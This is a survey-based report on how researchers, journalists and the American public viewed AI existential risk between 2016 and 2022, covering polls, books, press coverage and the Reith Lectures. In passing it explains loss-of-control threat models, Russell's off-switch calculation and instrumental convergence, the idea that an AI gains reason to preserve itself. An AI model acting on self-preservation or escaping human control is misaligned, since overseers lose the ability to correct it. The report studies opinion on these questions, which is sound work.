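The language models that later brought advanced AI to public notice came from natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed this field in May and June 2022. Its results cover 327 respondents who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences in the previous three years, about 5 percent of those who qualified. Americans were heavily overrepresented, and more than a third of respondents had found the survey through Twitter, so it is a rougher guide to researchers' views than the three larger surveys.

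Fifty-eight percent of respondents agreed that understanding the possible development of AGI, including its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57 percent thought recent work on large models was a significant step toward AGI. Thirty-six percent found it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed objected only to the comparison with nuclear war and said they would have accepted a milder one. Others objected to the word "decisions" because they attributed whatever a system does to the people who built and deployed it.

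Eighty-seven percent of respondents expected NLP research to be good for the world on balance, and almost a quarter of all respondents both held that view and found a catastrophe plausible. AGI did not stand out among the field's worries, as 60 percent thought the carbon footprint of training large models should be a major concern.

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many of their peers would agree with each statement. Respondents expected 47 percent to believe that existing techniques, scaled up with more data and computing power, could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17 percent did. A vocal minority had apparently led others to greatly overestimate its size. On AGI, respondents guessed fairly accurately that their colleagues were split. It is therefore hard to argue that concern about AGI stayed quiet in this field because worried researchers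 each thought they were alone.

### People who had made the risk their job

In surveys, people already working on existential risk from AI gave much higher estimates. In May 2021 an employee of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people at organizations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Bostrom's institute, and 44 replied. One question was how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30 percent and the mean about 40 percent.

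Another team had sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 responded. The main results were published in 2021. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10 percent and the mean was 23 percent, although the definition was wider in one respect, since it included wars and deliberate misuse. Respondents disagreed greatly about which kind of catastrophe was most likely, and they rated their own confidence at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

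Selection explains much of the gap between these figures and the 2 to 5 percent in the conference surveys. If 900 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 2 percent and the other 100 put it at 30 percent, their average is just under 5 percent. If one in a hundred of the first group and one in five of the second then took jobs in AI safety, the field would gain 9 people from the first group and 20 from the second. A survey of these 29 would find a median of 30 percent and an average of 21 percent, though nobody had changed their mind.

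Answers also differed between organizations. In the 2021 survey, MIRI's staff averaged about 80 percent on the question about intentions, while respondents who named another employer averaged 28 percent. MIRI's staff made up about a fifth of the people who named an employer in that survey and only one of 43 in the earlier one, which helps explain why two surveys of much the same community had such different results. The wording and the answer options also differed. The earlier survey offered fourteen choices below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

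The specialists may still have been right. They had generally spent more time on the question than other researchers, and people who choose a career in building AI are also a selected group, since they tend to have reasons to think well of it. But the specialists' figures don't represent the opinion of AI experts as a whole, and the specialists disagreed too widely among themselves to support any single number.

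### Two books and the skeptics' answers

In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, Stuart Russell proposed a remedy for the danger he had been warning about for years. He argued that engineers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. Instead, a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what those are, and learn about them from what people do.

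Russell used a calculation to show why uncertainty about its owner's preferences would make a machine safer. A robot is deciding whether to book its owner a hotel room. It estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with every value equally likely. If it books at once, the expected value is the average, +10. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. It can also propose the booking and let her switch it off if she objects. She will object in the 40 percent of cases where the value is negative, which gives 0, and accept in the other 60 percent, where the value averages +30. The expected value of asking is 0.6 × 30, or +18, so the robot does best by leaving her in control of the switch.

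The result depends on the robot being uncertain, because a robot certain that the booking was worth +10 would gain nothing by asking. It also depends on the owner knowing her own interests well enough to object at the right times. The calculation doesn't show how to build such uncertainty into a large neural network, the kind of system companies were building.

In *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. The largest risk was AI that did not share human values, at one in ten, compared with one in thirty for engineered pandemics and about one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change. Ord presented these as rough judgments. For AI he started from about an even chance that machines would outperform people at almost every task within the century, a view he attributed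 to experts and that many researchers supported. His estimate therefore implies about a one in five chance of disaster if such machines are built. That figure was mostly his own judgment, and it was four times the median answer in the 2016 survey, which also assumed that the machines would exist.

One skeptic, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2016 and published the results under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity". Of the 80 who responded, 67.5 percent expected superintelligence in more than 25 years and 25 percent said never. These results are consistent with the other surveys, where the typical date was also more than 25 years away. Etzioni asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, so his poll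 did not support the headline.

Mitchell made a more interesting objection in the *New York Times* in October 2019, one that surveys of arrival dates could not settle. She doubted that a machine could surpass people in general intelligence and still lack the common sense to see what they meant by an instruction. She argued that in people, intelligence is bound up with goals, values and social life, and that there was no reason to think a machine could have intelligence without the rest. Russell's position relied on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a machine may understand perfectly well what people want without wanting it too.

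Other critics thought the discussion was about the wrong machines. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors argued in their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots" that language models stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. The dangers they described were biased training data, environmental damage and readers who mistake fluent text for understanding. These are present harms, and a reader could accept all of them and still agree with Russell. But researchers had limited time, and those persuaded that language models were not a step toward general intelligence had less reason to spend it on the problem Russell raised.

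The warnings may also have reached researchers in a form that didn't suit them. Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts about the risk in March 2022. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) recounts that machine-learning researchers preferred material by people in their own field, with more technical content and less philosophy. Ord and Bostrom were philosophers writing for the general public.

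### How many people worked on the problem, and with how much money

Concern about advanced AI was far more common than work on its safety. Estimates of the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety were about 30 for 2017, about 50 for 2020 (from Vox) and under 100 for 2021. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) estimated that in September 2022 the field had about 300 technical researchers and 100 others. He noted that the generally accepted figure had been around 100 until then, so some of the apparent growth may come from better counting. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) also estimated a total of 400, raising an earlier estimate of 300, and thought the true figure could be anywhere between 200 and 1,000.

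By one estimate from the time, more than 100,000 people were working to make AI more capable. Even the highest count of people working on AI risk in 2022 would mean about one for every hundred working on capabilities, and the figures for 2020 suggest closer to one in a thousand. By 2025 the number working on risk had grown to roughly 1,100, nearly half of them in non-technical work such as policy.

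Estimates of spending are just as rough. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity for which Hilton wrote, estimated that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. The AI Index put worldwide corporate investment in AI that year at about $68 billion, including mergers and share sales. That is around seven cents spent on reducing the risks for every hundred dollars invested, though the two sums measure somewhat different kinds of spending. Much of the safety money came from a handful of donors, which made it precarious. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, encouraged AI Impacts to run the 2022 survey but never paid for it, because FTX went bankrupt.

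The share was somewhat larger among published papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that about 2 percent of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. Its definition was broad and included much work on the reliability of existing systems. The share dealing with loss of control of advanced AI must have been smaller, but nobody seems to have a trustworthy figure for it.

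### How opinion moved after 2022

Researchers' forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved sharply in 2023. In that year's follow-up survey, respondents saw an even chance of this happening by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in 2022. They did not see an even chance of every occupation being automated until 2116, so the inconsistency in the earlier surveys remained. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

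*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a 2025 survey in which 78 percent of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reason to preserve itself. LeCun had disputed this idea.

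## What the press reported in 2020 and 2021

Newspapers wrote a great deal about AI in 2020 and 2021, much of it critical, but very little about the possibility that people might lose control of AI. Two of the biggest technical stories of 2020 gave reporters good occasions to raise the subject, because they came from OpenAI and DeepMind, which both said openly that they were trying to build AGI.

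### GPT-3 and AlphaFold

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in June 2020. The model was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, released the year before, and some of its prose was hard to tell from a person's. In *GPT-3*, a column on the language-technology industry, Dale (2020) judged from the amount of press coverage that it was the most significant AI news event of the year. The technical press was impressed but reserved. MIT Technology Review called the model "shockingly good – and completely mindless". General news outlets sounded more anxious. BBC News asked "Have we seen our future?", and the Telegraph told its readers to be "very worried about AI-generated text".

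The articles were calmer than their headlines. According to Dale, reporters usually began with awe, sometimes worried about humanity's future now that AGI seemed to be in sight, and ended by admitting that anything like the machines in the *Terminator* films was a long way off. So advanced AI did come up in the coverage of GPT-3, but mostly as a fear that the writer raised and then dismissed. This is one well-informed reader's impression, since Dale did not count how often this happened and himself agreed that the fear was misplaced.

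The *New York Times* columnist Farhad Manjoo described more immediate worries in *How Do You Know A Human Wrote This?* (Manjoo, 2020). Manjoo warned of "frightening misuse" once computers could produce humanlike text in bulk, and noted that the model probably reflected society's biases and was poor at telling fact from fiction. Manjoo also thought a machine might soon replace newspaper columnists, which is a fear of losing work rather than of losing control of AI.

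On September 8, 2020, The Guardian published an essay under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" Its editors had told GPT-3 to convince readers that robots come in peace. The model produced eight essays, and the editors combined the best parts of each. The argument that followed was about the editing rather than whether machines would turn on people. The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) criticized the newspaper the same day for hiding how much human help GPT-3 had received. Dale thought that The Guardian's contributors might take offense at its claim that editing GPT-3 was no different from editing a person.

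In November 2020, The New York Times published *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)*. The range of skills in that headline was a reason to think about more general systems. By then, people had used GPT-3 to write poetry, do arithmetic, play chess and produce computer code. But its failures were just as easy to see. Its longer texts drifted into nonsense, and many of the most impressive examples were the best of several attempts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the hype was "way too much".

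DeepMind's AlphaFold made the news on November 30, 2020. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and AlphaFold could predict shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. In *Know when to fold ’em*, a long feature for Fortune, Kahn (2020) explained that finding a single shape with X-rays took about a year and $120,000. Kahn also wrote that Demis Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind in pursuit of AGI, and quoted his plan "to solve intelligence, and then use it to solve everything else". Kahn included this in Hassabis's life story to explain why a company known for playing games had taken up biology.

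MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) did not mention AGI and described Hassabis's larger goal as AI that helps people understand the world. It quoted Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had written protein-folding software himself. He had expected the progress DeepMind made between 2018 and 2020 to take ten years, and he called its speed "shocking, in a way". The article did not discuss what else experts might be misjudging by that much. It went on to new drugs and enzymes that digest waste, which was a sensible choice during a pandemic. The *New York Times* headline collected by Google News was also about drug discovery.

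### Police cameras, exam grades and a dismissal at Google

The angriest AI stories of 2020 were about systems already in use. In June, while Americans were protesting the police killing of George Floyd, IBM announced it was leaving the facial-recognition business. Amazon and Microsoft said they would not let police use their facial-recognition software for the time being. Critics feared that such software would give police too much control over people, not that people would lose control of it. They objected that it misidentified Black people more often than white people and that police could use it to track protesters.

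In August 2020, after the pandemic had forced schools in England to cancel exams, the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust the A-level grades that teachers had predicted for their students. It relied heavily on each school's past results and lowered nearly 40 percent of the teachers' grades. Students marched in protest, and within days the government went back to the teachers' predictions. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, later blamed a "mutant algorithm", though the algorithm had done what Ofqual designed it to do. It was a statistical formula that used no machine learning, so whether a count of AI news includes the affair depends on the words reporters used.

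In December 2020, Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, though the company described her departure as a resignation. She and Google had been in dispute over the "stochastic parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models. The story was relevant to people worried about advanced AI, because it concerned the same technology as GPT-3 and whether a company would let its own staff criticize it. But the dispute publicized the paper's warnings, which were about present harms.

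The AI Index searched more than 60,000 English-language news sources and 500,000 blogs for articles from 2020 that combined an AI term with an ethics term such as "fairness", "privacy" or "accountability", and found 3,047. A fifth were about facial recognition. Gebru's dismissal accounted for 3.5 percent, or just over 100 articles, although it happened in December. IBM's withdrawal accounted for 2.5 percent, slightly less than the Vatican's plan for AI ethics. The biggest single story was a European Commission policy paper, at 5.9 percent.

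The search terms also included "human control" and "human values", which a writer on advanced AI might well use. But software sorted the articles into large themes such as official guidelines, biased algorithms, data privacy and self-driving cars. A few articles about losing control of AI may be scattered among those themes, but there were evidently too few to form a theme of their own.

### The Reith Lectures

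The warning did get one very large platform, the BBC's Reith Lectures, which a prominent thinker gives on national radio each year. The BBC chose Stuart Russell for 2021. He was the first computer scientist in the role, according to *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), an announcement from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he founded. His first lecture introduced AI and its prospects, the second dealt with weapons and the third with jobs. The fourth, about keeping control of increasingly capable systems, had a broadcast date of December 22, according to *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021), a notice from UKRI, Britain's research funding agency.

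Russell was asked in the interview that became BBC News' *Reith Lectures* whether the world had reached a point of extreme danger, and he replied, "I think so, yes." He thought so partly because the algorithms of 2021, though nowhere near human abilities, could still have a large effect with billions of copies running at once. He also thought it "entirely plausible" that AI able to do nearly anything a person can would arrive within the lifetimes of his listeners or their children. As an example, he imagined a town that needs a school, where machines would find the site, obtain the permits, consult the principal about the design and finish the building within a week. He hoped the lectures would leave people a little afraid, as he thought they should be about the climate.

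In The Guardian's *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’* (2021), Russell compared progress in AI to the development of the atom bomb and called for international treaties. He told the paper that most experts expected machines more intelligent than people this century. He also said that a machine could be dangerous without beating people at everything, since social-media algorithms already had great control over what people read and watched. The headline reflected this last point, saying that AI was "starting to have big real-world impact".

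Prospect's review of the lectures, *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), took them seriously. It described Bostrom's example of a machine that is told to make paperclips and dismantles the Earth for material. It also gave an objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thought it absurd that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would put it in charge without testing it, or that a machine clever enough to rewire brains would misunderstand a simple instruction. The reviewer did not think Pinker was necessarily right, but wondered whether a machine that ignored people's wishes was really intelligent. Russell's answer to that was the orthogonality thesis. The review then turned to more immediate dangers, such as software that proposes legal judgments or trades shares almost instantly.

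Adrian Hilton, who directed an AI institute at the University of Surrey, responded to Russell's December 15 lecture in the university's *Teamwork between people and machines crucial to future of AI* (2021). He complained that Russell assumed people would lose control, when they could design AI that left the final decision to humans. Russell agreed that better design was the answer, and his lecture on how to do it was due the following week.

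### How typical were these stories?

Two media researchers collected 3,098 articles about AI that the *New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* published between January 2010 and May 2021. Each article used "AI" or "artificial intelligence" at least twice in the text, or once in the headline or summary. The number of articles a year nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015, kept rising until 2018 and then began to fall. When GPT-3 came out in 2020, these outlets were therefore covering AI less than they had in 2018.

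The researchers used software to group the articles by their most distinctive words. This produced 14 frames, including health care, games, weapons, and competition with China. None was about advanced AI. Articles about government and regulation increased from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. Coverage also became more critical. On average, the two newspapers were slightly negative about AI, while the two technology titles were slightly positive.

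The researchers searched the articles for phrases about four kinds of risk: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and cyberwar, and disinformation. About 55 percent of the articles mentioned at least one, most often bias. The researchers had no list of phrases for existential risk, so they would have counted an article about human extinction as mentioning no risk unless it also mentioned one of the other four, for example by discussing hacking. The study is good evidence that the press was becoming more alert to present harms, but it isn't evidence either way about attention to advanced AI.

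For *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources for the years 2012 to 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI. The researchers then searched for phrases typical of four frames: AI as a race between countries or companies, as a source of wealth, as a destroyer of jobs, and as a weapon that chooses its own targets.

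| Frame | Articles, 2012 to 2020 | Articles, 2020 | Share of AI articles, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Killer Robots is the closest of these to advanced AI. Its search terms included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", but also many from the debate on weapons, such as "laws of war". In 2015 it was almost as common as Competition, but by 2020 it was the rarest of the four. The 96 articles from 2020 must include many about military drones, so probably far fewer were about losing control of advanced AI.

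The percentages need careful interpretation, however, because 43 percent of the AI articles came from three services that distribute press releases, and companies seldom use press releases to warn that their products may threaten humanity. The *New York Times* supplied about 3 percent of the AI articles but 121 of the 480 in the Killer Robots frame. Over the nine years, that frame accounted for roughly 3 percent of the newspaper's AI articles, compared with 0.4 percent of the whole collection.

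The search also missed some articles. Imbrie and colleagues checked a sample of 250 and found six that used one of the frames without any of the expected phrases, which they considered a low number. But six in 250 is 2.4 percent, and the search had found frames in only 2.6 percent of AI articles, so it may have missed nearly as many as it caught. Even if doubled, the 2020 figure for Killer Robots would be below half a percent.

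The Georgetown collection did not include the *Washington Post* or the *Wall Street Journal*. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) covers both, along with the *New York Times*, from July 2021 to June 2022. It examines the 208 articles that dealt with AI in the headline or first paragraph, about four a week across the three papers. Three graduate students read and coded them. This is the best available evidence of what leading American papers printed about AI shortly before ChatGPT, though only half of that period falls in 2021.

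The most common complaint, found in 53 percent of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. A quarter raised bias or inequality, and a fifth raised surveillance or privacy. Nine percent, or about 19 articles, mentioned an unforeseen or runaway risk, a category that could include more than advanced AI. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. One was probably the *Washington Post* column whose author wondered whether people had created "something we cannot govern". The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used them mostly criticized them as unrealistic. In June 2022, for instance, Gebru and her former Google colleague Margaret Mitchell urged journalists not to believe companies' claims to be creating "über-intelligence".

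Newspapers neglected the future of AI in general, including advanced AI, rather than avoiding stories about extinction in particular. Vicsek and colleagues found that mass unemployment, a staple of AI coverage in the 2010s, came up in only five of the 208 articles. Nine in ten articles concentrated on the present. Only five were entirely about the future, and four of those stressed its benefits.

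The tone also depended on whom reporters quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product described, 71 percent were mainly favorable, compared with 12 percent of those that quoted nobody with such a stake. Activists, the most critical group, appeared in just eight articles.

### Counting existential risk itself

Very few people have tried to count articles about existential risk from AI. In the Netherlands, a new organization that campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risk counted seven in the national print media in 2021, not including two it had placed itself, in De Telegraaf and Het Parool.

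The organization aimed to increase the number of articles by 25 percent, and going from seven to nine was an increase of 29 percent. It would have missed the target if it had found nine earlier articles and the same two new ones. It published this result without its search terms or a list of the articles, so outsiders can't easily check the count. A small number is at least plausible, because a campaign that follows a subject closely is unlikely to have overlooked dozens of articles.

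Nerlich searched for "existential risk" and AI and found about 200 British newspaper articles over 16 years. The same search of all English-language news returned more than 2,000, with a noticeable rise from around 2017. She did not publish totals for individual years, including 2020 and 2021. Her year-by-year account of the British coverage discusses Toby Ord's book under 2020 and has no entry for 2021.

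That gap is odd for the year of the Reith Lectures, but the wording of the search may partly explain it. BBC News introduced Russell's subject as an "existential threat", and a newspaper article that used only that phrase would not have matched. The search could also have counted irrelevant articles, such as a business article that mentioned AI in one paragraph and called rising interest rates an existential risk to small banks in another. Nobody can tell which error is larger without reading the articles.

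A more recent study of news about AI's harms, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), has a separate category for existential risks. They appeared in 6.7 percent of the North American articles and 9 percent of the European ones. These percentages are of articles about negative impacts, not of all AI coverage. If a third of AI articles dealt with harms, 6.7 percent of that third would be about 2 percent of the total.

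For leading American newspapers in 2021 and early 2022, 2 percent is also a reasonable guess. Vicsek and colleagues found mentions of a threat to humanity in a "few" of 208 articles. If that means four, the share was 2 percent, and most of the four probably mentioned the threat only in passing. In the broader American collection for 2020, which includes many press releases, the share was almost certainly below half a percent. There seem to be no comparable figures for television and radio, for newspapers in China, or for the British press, although Russell had his largest audience in Britain.

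## What the public thought in 2020 and 2021

Few newspaper articles about AI in these years mentioned a threat to humanity, but when asked, many people said they worried about losing control of AI. In September 2021, two thirds of American adults told a polling company they were concerned about AI becoming uncontrollable. Two months later, another pollster let people give their own reasons for worrying about AI, and only about 3 percent of adults said it might become too powerful. Both surveys were large and national, so most of the difference must come from the questions.

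### What Americans expected in 2018

The best baseline is the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) survey of 2,000 Americans, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran in June 2018. They asked how likely it was that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines better than the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks, would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* gives the median answers as 54 percent by 2028, 70 percent by 2038 and 88 percent by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe also combined the answers using the method Grace and colleagues had used for AI researchers. By that method, the public saw an even chance by 2026, while the researchers saw one by 2061.

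The researchers surveyed in 2016 had answered a harder question, about machines that beat all humans at every task. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained the gap, partly because the public had given similar answers in a 2017 pilot survey. But the pilot's definition required only the intelligence of an average person, so it could not show how the public would have answered the harder question. The 2019 survey of researchers is better evidence for their view, because its definition was close to the one the public had seen and the researchers still gave an even chance of such machines by 2060.

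A firm belief that advanced AI was far away was probably not what kept the public from paying attention to it. Many respondents were no doubt guessing, but they would presumably have guessed low if they had thought of advanced AI as science fiction. People with a degree in computer science or engineering gave similar answers, with a median of 50 percent for 2028.

Zhang and Dafoe also asked people how good or bad the overall long-run impact on humanity would be if such machines were one day developed. Thirty-four percent expected harm, including 12 percent who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Just over a quarter expected the machines to do good, and 18 percent said they didn't know.

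The public's 12 percent can't be compared directly with the 9 percent that researchers had on average given to an extremely bad outcome in 2016. Each member of the public chose a single outcome, whereas each researcher spread 100 percent across all of them. A person who saw a one-in-ten chance of extinction but thought a good outcome more likely would have counted toward the researchers' figure but not the public's.

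Some people who expected harm did not oppose the technology. Thirty-one percent of respondents supported developing high-level machine intelligence, 27 percent opposed it, and most of the rest took neither side.

People also rated AI low relative to other dangers. In a separate question, GovAI had several hundred people rate each of 15 global risks. On average, they put the likelihood of "harmful consequences of AI" at 45 percent, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest on the list. Natural disasters got 69 percent and cyberattacks 68. On the size of the impact, AI came second from last, just above a failure to address climate change. Respondents could take "harmful consequences" to mean anything from lost jobs to extinction, so the low rating doesn't specifically reflect their views on advanced AI.

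### How little people had heard

In February and March 2020, a few months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,700 American adults for researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. Respondents read that AI typically means the ability of machines to do tasks that normally require human intelligence.

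One question came close to measuring attention: how often people came across certain kinds of news on social media while online for another purpose. Two thirds said they never or rarely saw anything about AI. Only 8 percent said they saw it often or always, compared with 46 percent for politics and current events.

People had heard more about AI products than about advances in what AI could do. Three quarters were at least somewhat aware that companies were developing self-driving cars. But two thirds knew little or nothing about an AI system that had correctly answered more than 90 percent of the questions on an eighth-grade science test. Of the seven developments on the list, that result was arguably the most relevant to whether machines were gaining broader abilities.

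None of the questions dealt with machines that match people across most tasks or escape their control, so respondents who seemed alarmed about the future may have been thinking of lost jobs or false news stories. Fifty-two percent disagreed that society was prepared for the effects of AI, and 69 percent agreed that AI would have unintended consequences. About 65 percent thought it at least likely that AI would "give some people too much power", which is a worry about people. The closest question to advanced AI was whether AI would "change what it means to be human", which 39 percent thought at least likely.

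Most respondents did not seem to have settled views. 76 percent said AI would be at least "somewhat" risky for democratic society, and 65 percent said it would be at least "somewhat" beneficial. "Somewhat" was the most popular answer to both questions. People who followed science and technology news closely had more definite opinions. They were much more likely than those who ignored such news to support the use of AI (62 percent versus 25), but also more likely to expect unintended consequences (77 percent versus 55).

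### When pollsters named the danger

In September 2021 the polling company Morning Consult asked about control directly. It interviewed 2,200 American adults online from September 8 to 10 for the Stevens Institute of Technology, a university in New Jersey. The survey listed 18 "potential negative consequences of greater AI adoption in everyday life", and about half of the sample rated how concerning each one was.

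Morning Consult's *A Perspective of Americans’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 67 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned about "artificial intelligence becoming uncontrollable", which ranked eighth among the concerns listed. Loss of privacy ranked first, at 74 percent, and AI gaining consciousness was well down the list at 57 percent. Racial or ethnic bias and gender bias ranked lowest, at 47 and 39 percent.

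This is almost the reverse of newspaper coverage, where bias was the most common risk and loss of control was a rare one. The public had evidently not just adopted the press's priorities. People more likely got the idea of uncontrollable machines from films, though Morning Consult did not ask where they had come across it.

The company also asked what people thought would happen. Fifty-two percent considered it likely that AI would become smarter than humans, and 51 percent considered it likely that humans would not be able to control it. Taken literally, the second result means that half of the adults in the United States expected the outcome Russell was warning about, although the question gave no date and did not explain what losing control would involve. More people thought that the positives of greater AI adoption outweighed the negatives (48 percent) than thought the opposite (29 percent).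 Since 67 percent were concerned about uncontrollable AI and 48 percent took a favorable view of AI overall, at least roughly 15 percent of adults must have done both.

The following month, from October 5 to 7, the Harris Poll surveyed 2,037 adults online for MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the American government. The survey mentioned some useful applications of AI, added that there were "potential downsides", and asked how concerned people were about five of these downsides. MITRE (2022) reported that 75 percent were very or somewhat concerned about malicious use, 72 percent about a lack of transparency, 69 percent about AI determining the actions of vehicles, and 69 percent about AI determining the actions of water, power and gas systems. Losing control of AI was not on the list, so respondents could not name it as their greatest fear.

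The fifth item was "AI creating/expanding social bias", which concerned 65 percent. Morning Consult's figure for racial and ethnic bias, from four weeks earlier, was 18 points lower. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in a month, so the wording and the rest of the questionnaire must account for most of the gap. Morning Consult's 67 percent for uncontrollable AI could also have been quite different with another questionnaire.

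The last of the 2021 polls was mainly about how people regard AIs morally and socially, especially AIs that could feel happiness or suffering. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies moral concern for animals and machines, surveyed 1,232 American adults in November and December. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) also included three statements about threats. Of those with an opinion, 64 percent agreed that "robots/AIs may be harmful to people in the USA" and 69 percent that they may be harmful to future generations, while fewer saw a threat to themselves.

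These percentages leave out respondents who chose "no opinion". Nearly 10 percent did so on the statement about future generations, so those who agreed made up about 63 percent of all adults. The word "may" also made the statement easy to accept. People who expected robots to take jobs would have agreed with it, as would people who expected human extinction. The contrast with personal harm is more informative, because people can believe in a danger without thinking about it very often if they expect it to come later and fall mainly on others.

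### When people chose their own words

Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022) gives the best evidence of what people had in mind. Pew surveyed 10,260 American adults from November 1 to 7, 2021. In its question, reprinted in SF Magazine's *The Gradual Acceptance of AI*, Pew first explained that AI programs "are designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognizing speech or pictures. It then asked whether the programs' increased use in daily life made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited.

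Thirty-seven percent of adults were more concerned than excited, 18 percent were more excited, and 45 percent were equally both. The more concerned group had grown to 52 percent by June 2026, according to SSRS's *Young adults concerned about AI* (2026). Pew then asked the people who leaned one way to write down their main reason. The second column below shows the reasons the more concerned group gave. The third column converts each figure into a share of all adults by multiplying it by 0.37.

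| Main reason for concern | Share of the more concerned | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of jobs | 19% | 7.0% |
| Privacy, surveillance or hacking | 16% | 5.9% |
| Loss of human connection and qualities | 12% | 4.4% |
| AI becoming too powerful | 8% | 3.0% |
| People misusing AI | 8% | 3.0% |
| Relying too much on AI | 7% | 2.6% |
| Failures and flaws in AI | 6% | 2.2% |

Of the 37 percent of people who were more concerned than excited, 8 percent cited AI becoming too powerful. That is about 3 percent of the public (0.37 × 0.08 = 0.0296), or roughly 300 people in a sample of Pew's size. The 8 percent figure is easy to misquote as a share of the whole public.

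The 3 percent could be too low, because it leaves out everyone who was equally concerned and excited. If those people had given reasons for their concern and mentioned AI's power at the same rate, the figure would be (0.37 + 0.45) × 0.08, or 6.6 percent. The 3 percent also leaves out people for whom AI's power was a second or third worry.

But the 3 percent figure could also be too high as a measure of attention to advanced AI. A person who thought that AI already had too much influence over what people buy and read might well have been counted in the same category. Pew had also raised the subject of AI. If it had instead asked an open question about the country's problems, AI would have competed with the pandemic and the economy, and far fewer than 3 percent would have named it. Pew's mention of "daily life" also pointed people toward present uses. Even so, people were free to write anything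 about AI, and jobs and privacy came up much more often.

### Why the answers differ so much

Morning Consult's 67 percent is more than twenty times Pew's 3 percent, but a person could count toward the first figure and not the second without being inconsistent. A truck driver who fears above all that AI will take her job might still tell Morning Consult that "artificial intelligence becoming uncontrollable" is concerning, along with every other item on its list. If Pew asked for her main reason, she would write "jobs". The 67 percent could also include someone who had never considered uncontrollable AI before Morning Consult mentioned it. The two polls don't show how many respondents were in each position.

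Comparing more of the questions helps, because some of them asked more of respondents than others did.

| What respondents did | Survey | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Called uncontrollable AI very or somewhat concerning | Morning Consult, September 2021 | 67% |
| Agreed that AI may harm future generations | Pauketat and colleagues, late 2021 | about 63% |
| Thought it likely that humans won't be able to control AI | Morning Consult, September 2021 | 51% |
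| Expected harm from high-level machine intelligence, when good and bad outcomes were both on offer | GovAI, June 2018 | 34% |
| Expected an "extremely bad" outcome, possibly extinction | GovAI, June 2018 | 12% |
| Wrote that AI was becoming too powerful, as their main reason for concern | Pew Research Center, November 2021 | about 3% |

The surveys differ in date and method, so small differences between rows mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. When asked, most people agreed that AI could be dangerous, and about half said a loss of control was likely. A third chose harm over benefit when offered both, and very few raised the matter unprompted.

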